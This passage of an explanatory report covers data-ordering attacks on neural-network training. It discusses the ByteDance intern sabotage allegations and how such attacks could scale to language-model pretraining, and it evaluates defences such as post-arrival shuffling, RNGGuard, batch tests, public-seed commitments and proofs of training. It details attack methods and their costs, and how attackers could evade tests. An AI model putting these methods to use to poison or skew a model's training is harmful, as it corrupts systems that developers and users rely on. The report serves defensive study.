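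The first court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the 8-million-yuan claim and the demand for a public apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending on 13 October 2026, according to Huxiu's *被字节开除员工估值2亿美元，“被投毒方陈述”流出* (2026). Tian admits part of the conduct. ITHome's *挑战李飞飞*, relaying an interview with Bloomberg, reports that he acknowledged shutting down another intern's program. Huxiu also summarises a podcast interview in which he said he intervened manually about five times over roughly ten days, using a program he had GPT write to stop or freeze the other intern's jobs. Stopping a job delays training but doesn't change the order of the data.

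The allegations that bear on data order come from two other documents:

- Former colleagues circulated a written account, which three people backed by name. According to Huxiu, it alleges that on 30 July 2024 the team found altered code in PyTorch's DataLoader, the component that assembles batches, inside a container (a packaged software environment) on one machine. It says that files found in Tian's directory the next day dealt with distributed sampling and gradient processing, among other things.
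- An unsigned web page, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, accuses him of changing random seeds, data loading and the direction of the optimiser's steps. It alleges that he made the changes inside containers, where the team's version-control system didn't record them.

Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the colleagues' new claims when Huxiu published its article. The accounts also differ on how long the interference lasted. It was ten days according to Tian, four months according to the colleagues, and five months according to the unsigned page.

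Even if the allegations are true, they don't establish an attack on data order. Someone who alters a DataLoader can reorder the examples, but can also corrupt them or make the program hang. Neither document explains what the altered code did, and in the press reports, neither the court nor the company describes a change to the data order.

The colleagues' account suggests why such an attack might be hard to trace. They describe intermittent failures from May to July 2024 that could have come from the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. Engineers reran jobs and searched logs, and someone eventually found the altered files by chance. If that is accurate, even conspicuous sabotage took months to identify. The engineers would have had less to investigate if the network had kept running and only learned a little less well.

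### Training on each example once

Developers often train large language models by making about one pass through a very large collection of text. An attacker using the published black-box method would still be recording the data when such a run ended. But an attacker with a copy of the data can prepare before training starts, and if the developer uses public text, the attacker may be able to get a copy without breaking in.

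An attacker could prepare the order with little computation. Sorting by loss requires only a forward pass on each example, about a third of the computation needed to train on it. With a surrogate model one hundredth the size of the target, scoring the whole collection would take roughly 0.3% of the computation used for training. The ranking would become outdated during a long run, but an attacker could avoid this by sorting text by language or source, which doesn't change as the model learns.

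The scale of training also affects which variant of the attack is practical. A batch of 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), in sequences of about 4,000, holds around 1,000 sequences. Random differences between batches of that size are about 5.6 times smaller than between batches of 32, so reordering the batches should do very little. The attacker would have to regroup the text into different batches. Li and colleagues' attack needs no recording epoch, but its 100 chosen examples would all land in the first batch, so their order would make no difference.

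Streaming may make regrouping easier. Programs that can't shuffle a whole collection at once often read it in sequence into a buffer that holds a limited number of examples. They repeatedly draw one at random from the buffer and replace it with the next example from the stream. Suppose the buffer holds 10,000 examples and the stream switches from English to French. About 23,000 draws after the switch, 90% of the buffer is French. In a collection of a million examples, half English and half French, this mixes the languages near the switch but leaves most of the collection sorted.

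An attacker who controlled the order in which examples are stored could control much of the training order without knowing the random seed. Many programs also shuffle the order of the files, but the attacker could fill each file with similar text. If the files are much larger than the shuffle buffer, the model would still receive long runs of similar examples.

Reordering documents can also change the training examples themselves. Developers often join short documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of equal length. An attacker who reorders the documents before this step changes which ones share a sequence, and therefore the context the model uses to predict the next word. The original documents stay intact, but the attack changes more than the order of the examples that reach the model.

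Gradient matching would take little computation but be hard to hide. Choosing ten hostile batches, each from 300 candidates, requires 3,000 gradients, or 0.6% of the computation in a run of 500,000 updates. But if an update normally takes 10 seconds, searching for one batch on the victim's own machines would stall training for 50 minutes. To avoid the delay, the attacker would need either comparable hardware elsewhere and a current copy of the parameters, or a smaller surrogate model, which might match the target poorly.

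Shumailov et al. and Li et al. experimented on small classifiers, so their results are a reason to test the attack on large language models but don't show that it works on them. Fine-tuning would be the natural place to start. It often makes several passes through a much smaller dataset than pretraining does, which gives a black-box attacker time to record the data. It also comes near the end of training, so less training with honest ordering remains to undo the damage. Ginjala et al.'s results for speech recognition suggest that even honest shuffles can affect the outcome of fine-tuning in a larger model.

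## Securing and checking the order

The simplest defence against a data-ordering attack is to reshuffle the data just before training, in a part of the system that the attacker can't reach. If that is impractical, the victim can check the order for signs of tampering. When the trainer might be the attacker, a customer or regulator needs evidence that nobody chose the order to influence the model.

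| Countermeasure | What it stops | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling after the data arrive | Reordering and reshuffling by storage, index or workers | Missing or repeated examples; attackers in the training loop | Memory, or a check on every example |
| Securing the random number generator | Predictable seeds and altered generators | Rearrangement after the program draws its random numbers | Slower random number calls |
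| Counting examples | Batch replacement | Reordering and reshuffling | A small log |
| Testing batches | Crude reshuffling and sorting | Batches or seeds picked from many random ones | Some extra computation |
| Deriving the order from a public seed and auditing it | A hidden choice of seed or order | Undisclosed restarts | Repeating part of the training |

Researchers have built and timed some of these defences, but apparently nobody has tested one on a network trained in an order chosen by an attacker. Any estimate of how well they would work therefore has to rely mostly on how the attacks work.

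### Shuffling after the data arrive

Suppose a compromised storage system sends the 200 examples of the one-parameter model in sorted order. If the training program collects all 200 before shuffling them itself, the attacker's order is gone and θ ends the epoch in its normal range around 0. This defense works against attackers in the storage system, the index or the prefetching workers, because the program builds the batches after their last chance to interfere.

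Shuffling doesn't restore examples that the attacker left out, so the program also has to count the examples it receives. It should crop and rotate the images itself, because otherwise the attacker could keep sending the same altered copies. That repetition may have caused most of the 12-point drop in the CIFAR-10 reordering experiments.

If the dataset is too big for memory, the program can shuffle it through a buffer, but this protects much less than a full shuffle. With a buffer of 20 examples, the sorted epoch would still leave θ at about −0.99. Even a buffer of 100, half the data, would leave it at about −0.27 on average.

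A better option for large datasets is to check each example. Before training, the victim stores a hash of every example together with its label and index number. The trusted program draws the order, requests examples by number and compares each one with its hash. In the hospital example, a storage company that returned record 90 instead of record 12 would fail this check. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for a million examples take up 32 megabytes. But decoding and cropping must come after the check, so the victim has to protect more of the code.

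A victim who can't do this for the whole run could do it for just the last epoch. Judging by Ganesh and colleagues' experiments with shared orders, a final epoch with an untampered order should undo most earlier attempts to skew fairness. It is less clear that it would remove a backdoor or restart learning in a network that had stalled.

### Securing the random number generator

Prabhu and colleagues designed RNGGuard to ensure that a program's random numbers come from a sound generator. It first scans the source code of PyTorch for functions that depend on a few basic random operations, including the one that shuffles a list. When the program runs, RNGGuard replaces those operations with its own versions. It has two modes:

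- Static mode enforces fixed rules. For example, if the program calls a random function without supplying a generator, RNGGuard supplies one seeded from the operating system.
- Dynamic mode runs statistical tests on the random numbers during training and gives a warning if their distribution looks wrong.

Prabhu and colleagues timed one epoch of training ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. They also timed differentially private training, which adds random noise to the gradients to protect individual records. This noise requires many more random numbers. The table gives the times in seconds.

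| Training | No RNGGuard | Static | Dynamic | Dynamic, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15 | 22 | 132 | Not reported |
| Differentially private | 55 | About 64 | 571 | 108 |

The optimised version tests only every tenth sequence of random numbers and lets training continue during the tests. (The paper gives the overhead of dynamic mode in private training as 650%, but going from 55 to 571 seconds is an increase of 938%.)

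A victim worried only about data order could avoid nearly all of this overhead, because a program usually shuffles its list once per epoch. Static mode added 0.007 milliseconds to shuffling 1,000 items, and dynamic mode added about half a millisecond.

RNGGuard should help when a program takes its seed from a clock or when an attacker has altered the generator. But the static rule described above applies only to calls that don't supply a generator, so it wouldn't cover PyTorch's distributed sampler, which supplies its own, with a public seed by default. RNGGuard's other checks might cover it, though Prabhu and colleagues report testing RNGGuard on a tampered function for drawing initial weights, not on a data-ordering attack.

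A sound random number generator can't protect the order if the attacker rearranges the data afterwards. RNGGuard can make sure that the program requests records in an unpredictable order, but not that the storage system returns the right ones. Someone who can edit the sampler could also sort the list after the shuffle. Prabhu and colleagues recommend guarding against edited code with existing tools such as in-toto and Sigstore, which help users verify that nobody has tampered with their software.

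### What randomness tests miss

Tampering with a random number generator can be hard to detect by testing its output. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) attacked randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times to estimate how much the input can change before the classifier's answer does. They made the estimate up to 81 times too large by changing one bit in some of the generator's 64-bit numbers. Changing fewer numbers still made it up to 18 times too large.

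Dahiya and colleagues then ran a standard set of 15 randomness tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One of these, the frequency test, checks whether a stream has about as many zeros as ones. With streams of a million bits, the milder attack passed this test in 299 of 1,000 trials, whereas NIST expects a good generator to pass at least 980. But NIST's recommended minimum for the test is only 100 bits, and the pass rate fell significantly only for streams longer than 100,000 bits. A victim who tested the minimum amount would probably have missed the attack. The researchers report that the full set takes hours to run, so testing continuously during training isn't practical either.

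A failed test doesn't prove an attack. MT19937, PyTorch's default generator on CPUs, failed the frequency test in all 1,000 trials although nobody had tampered with it. MT19937 is known to produce balanced bits, so the problem may have been in how the experiment recorded its output.

An attacker who wants to control data order can evade these tests by leaving the generator intact and choosing the seed. The output is then as likely to pass as output from any other seed.

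Testing the shuffled list of example numbers wouldn't help much. Every order of the numbers 1 to 50,000 contains the same numbers, and if an attacker sorts the examples by loss, their numbers will still look random unless the stored list was already arranged by difficulty. The harm comes from the order of the examples themselves, which a test of the numbers alone doesn't examine.

### Counting examples and testing batches

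Logging the examples that reach the network and counting repeats would expose batch replacement, but not reordering or reshuffling, which don't change the counts. Under honest shuffling, each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images arrives once per epoch, so ten extra batches of 32 would show up as 320 repeats. The logging program has to identify images by their contents, because an attacker in the storage system could return the wrong image under the right number.

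Reshuffling can change the mix of classes in each batch, which the victim can check with a chi-squared test. For each class *c*, let $O_c$ be the number of examples in the batch and $E_c$ the number expected. The score is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_c \frac{(O_c - E_c)^2}{E_c}$$

In a CIFAR-10 batch of 128, the expected number is 12.8 per class. Honest batches have an average score of 9, which is the test's number of degrees of freedom (ten classes minus one, because the counts must add up to 128). About one honest batch in a thousand scores above 28. A batch with only one class scores

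$$\frac{(128-12.8)^2}{12.8} + 9\times\frac{(0-12.8)^2}{12.8} = 1{,}152$$

so the test would catch it immediately.

A more careful attacker could send batches with 30 cats and 10 or 11 pictures of every other class. Each batch scores only about 26, but if the victim adds up the counts from 39 consecutive batches, a tenth of an epoch, the combined score is about 1,000. Adding up the counts from the whole epoch would be useless, because every class appears exactly 5,000 times and the score is zero in any order.

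The attacker could also keep the classes balanced and sort by loss within each class. To detect this, the victim could save a copy of the network at the start of the epoch and use it to compute the average loss of every batch. The victim would then rank the batches by loss and calculate the correlation between each batch's rank and the rank of the next batch delivered.

Without an attack, this correlation should be close to 0 in an epoch of 391 batches, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. It would be near +1 if the attacker sorted the batches by loss in either direction, and near −1 under either oscillating rule, because those rules alternate between high and low losses. The attacker's surrogate would rank the batches somewhat differently from the victim's network. But even if the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.5, the measured value would be about 0.25 or −0.25, five standard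 deviations from zero.

This test would also detect the reordering of whole batches, which leaves the class counts in each batch normal. The extra pass through the data takes roughly a third as much computation as training. No source reports trying the test, and an attacker could evade it by sorting less thoroughly, though that should also weaken the attack.

Short attacks leave less evidence. The images that Li and colleagues moved to the front would fill fewer than two batches, and the class counts in those batches might be normal. Checking the network for dead units early in training would be more direct than counting classes.

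Tests of single batches are weakest against gradient matching, where each hostile batch is the best of 300 random ones. If a test flags an honest batch with probability *a*, the probability that it flags at least one of the 300 candidates is at most 300*a*, and so is the probability that it flags the chosen one. A test with one false alarm per 100,000 honest batches therefore catches the chosen batch at most 0.3% of the time. This limit applies to any test of a single batch, even one that examines gradients.

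Evidence can still build up over several batches. If gradient matching favours pictures of the target class, ten chosen batches of 128 might contain about 230 such pictures instead of the expected 128, an excess of more than nine standard deviations. If the attack came at the end of training, the victim would notice this by counting the target-class pictures in the last ten batches. The excess would be much harder to see if the attacker scattered the chosen batches among honest ones.

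### Using a seed that nobody chose

An exact comparison is better than a statistical test. If the training program logs the seed and a hash of each example as it arrives, anyone with the data and the code can repeat the shuffle and compare the two orders. This requires no training and reveals even one example out of place, so it can detect all three variants of the attack. It works only if the attacker cannot alter the log and the random number generator gives the same results on both machines.

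But a reproducible order isn't necessarily fair. An attacker can try a thousand seeds, keep the most useful one and record it truthfully. An auditor who repeats the run will get the same result. As before, a statistical test with false-alarm rate *a* catches the chosen order with probability at most 1,000*a*.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. Auditors have a method for drawing samples that could serve this purpose. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes several versions in which the organisers fix the list of items before anyone knows the random value that will select from it. Applied to training, the method would work like this:

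1. The trainer publishes a commitment *S*, which is a hash of the data in stored order, the code and the training settings. The trainer can't change any of these later without changing the hash.
2. At a time announced in advance, a public source produces a random value *R*. NIST runs one such source, called a randomness beacon.
3. The program computes the seed from both:

$$\text{seed} = \text{Hash}(S \,\|\, R)$$

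where the two bars mean that *R* is added to the end of *S*.

Both parts are necessary. If the seed depended only on *S*, the trainer could add a meaningless comment to the code, get a new seed and repeat until the order was favourable. If it depended only on *R*, the trainer could wait for *R*, work out the shuffle and rearrange the stored data to cancel it.

The trainer could still abandon a run with an unfavourable order and start again. After ten undisclosed attempts, the chance of having found a one-in-a-thousand order is about 1%. The trainer could achieve the same effect by preparing many commitments before *R* appears and using only the best. The trainer therefore has to publish every commitment and account for the unused ones.

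The commitment should also specify when training stops or how the trainer will choose among saved models. Fairness varies from epoch to epoch even under ordinary shuffling, so a trainer free to choose among models saved at 200 different epochs could pick an unusually unfair one without manipulating the data order.

These precautions are for when outsiders don't trust the trainer. An honest trainer worried only about attackers can use a secret seed from the operating system.

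### Checking that training followed the log

A dishonest trainer could log the correct order but train in a different one. To rule this out, an auditor has to check that the logged order produced the model's parameters. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves the parameters at regular checkpoints and the auditor repeats selected stretches of training between checkpoints.

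*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) reports that later studies found weaknesses in this scheme. For example, a cheat can invent a log that starts from parameters that are supposedly random but close to the final ones, or construct batches whose updates lead to the desired parameters.

Choi and colleagues extend proof-of-learning to catch trainers who lie about their data. The auditor receives the code, the checkpoints and the data in their training order. Starting from checkpoint $W_{i-1}$, the auditor repeats a stretch of training and compares the result, $\hat{W}_i$, with the trainer's next checkpoint, $W_i$:

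$$\text{error} = \frac{\|\hat{W}_i - W_i\|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{W}_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\right)}$$

The error is the distance between the final parameters of the two runs, divided by the average distance the parameters moved during a run. If the parameters moved 10 units in each run and ended 0.1 apart, the error is 0.01. The auditor has to set a tolerance for rounding differences between machines.

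Repeating the whole training run would take too much compute to do often, so auditors have to sample. If a run is divided into 100 equal stretches and the trainer used a false order in 10, an auditor who repeats 5 at random has a 42% chance of checking at least one of them. If only the final stretch is false, the chance is 5%. An auditor should therefore always repeat the end of training, where an attack on fairness is most effective.

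Choi and colleagues also offer a test that takes less compute, based on memorisation. They measure how much lower a model's loss is on a training example than on held-out examples. In experiments on the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, with up to a billion parameters, this gap was on average largest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the example. The pattern depended on the actual data order, so it can indicate roughly when the model trained on each example.

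The test can't reveal the order of examples between neighbouring checkpoints. If the trainer saves only one checkpoint per epoch, the model sees every example between each pair of checkpoints, so the test gives almost no information about the order within the epoch. Detecting a maliciously ordered epoch would require several checkpoints within it.

The same measurements can give an upper bound on how many of the claimed examples the trainer skipped. Suppose that, between two checkpoints, memorisation rises by less than some threshold for 10% of the held-out examples. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should also fall below the threshold. If only 2% of the claimed examples do, at most about 20% of the claimed examples were skipped. This would help to detect batch replacement, though it would probably miss a few omissions.

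Choi and colleagues report that their methods can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of a training run. The methods also require trainers to commit to the data order in advance, which blocks the kind of forged log that Thudi and colleagues describe because a forger can't choose convenient batches afterwards. But Choi and colleagues don't claim their methods are provably secure, and the auditor needs access to confidential data and parameters.

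### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof of training would avoid giving the auditor that access. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines such a proof by three properties. First, an honest trainer can produce a valid proof. Second, anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the stated training algorithm would produce the model. Third, the proof reveals nothing about the data or model beyond the commitments to them. The paper's system works for XGBoost, which builds collections of decision trees, but not for networks trained with SGD.

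A proof of training doesn't necessarily rule out a data-ordering attack. If the statement being proved lets the trainer supply any order as a secret input, a model trained in an order chosen by an attacker can still have a valid proof. The statement must also require that the order came from a seed nobody could choose.

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) describe a system that includes batch selection in the proof. A verifier can either replay the selection or check a proof that hides the examples' index numbers. They report that proving one update takes 17 to 31 seconds and checking the final proof takes less than 0.2 seconds. At that rate, proving 1,000 updates one after another would take about 5 to 9 hours.

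The system covers only fine-tuning that changes a small set of added parameters, and it relies on approximations that make the model slightly worse at predicting text. The figures also need independent confirmation, because the preprint is uneven and digresses at length into subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing.

Proving a full training run is much harder. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training takes far more computation than producing a single output and often involves random choices. It describes ZkAudit, a system in which the trainer commits to the data and the parameters and proves that training on that data produced those parameters. Auditors can later request proofs of other facts about the data and parameters. They could check whether the order matched the seed, but only if the trainer had also committed to the order.

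A trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can prove which code it is running, could require less computation. Akgül and colleagues argue that such hardware can't by itself settle disputes about which data a trainer used. A shuffling program inside the environment would still have to check the examples as they arrive.

### Learning rate, batch size and class balance

Lowering the learning rate can weaken some attacks without new security software. At a rate of 0.001, an attacker who repeats the sorted order in every epoch moves θ only to about −0.05, compared with almost −1 at a rate of 0.1. But the lower rate also slows honest training. Moving θ nine-tenths of the way to a target takes 22 updates at a rate of 0.1 and about 2,300 at 0.001. Shumailov and colleagues' search of training settings doesn't establish a safe rate for neural networks.

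Larger batches should weaken reordering and white-box triggers, but they don't protect against reshuffling, and they may make it worse. Shumailov and colleagues' results for reshuffling CIFAR-100, with the attacker collecting fresh data every epoch, give these test accuracies in per cent:

| Attack | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 74.1 | 74.5 |
| Low to high | 56.6 | 47.7 | 13.4 |
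| High to low | 62.4 | 42.7 | 13.1 |
| Oscillation inward | 58.0 | 58.0 | 17.0 |
| Oscillation outward | 57.6 | 23.6 | 12.8 |

These results come from single runs, and larger batches also mean fewer updates per epoch. Still, accuracy without an attack hardly changed with batch size, while accuracy under all four attacks was much lower at a batch size of 128 than at 32. The attacker can fill a larger batch with similar examples, so the extra examples don't make it more representative.

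Class-balanced batches are a more direct defense, because an attacker can't create single-class batches if the program gives every batch the same share of each class. Balancing by group as well as label would prevent the skewed final batches that made income predictions less fair to women. In the one-parameter example, balancing the batches stops the attack completely.

An attacker could still sort examples by loss within each class, and apparently nobody has tested balanced batches against this attack. The closest evidence is Mohtashami and colleagues' result for ordinary mixed batches, which didn't involve an order chosen by an attacker.

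The program has to balance the batches after the attacker's last chance to regroup the examples. If it can hold the whole dataset at that point, an ordinary shuffle gives most of the protection. Balancing is more useful for large datasets, where the program could read each class from a separate stream. It works less well for rare groups. A group that makes up 1% of the data supplies only about one example for every three batches of 32, so most batches can't include it unless the program repeats examples.
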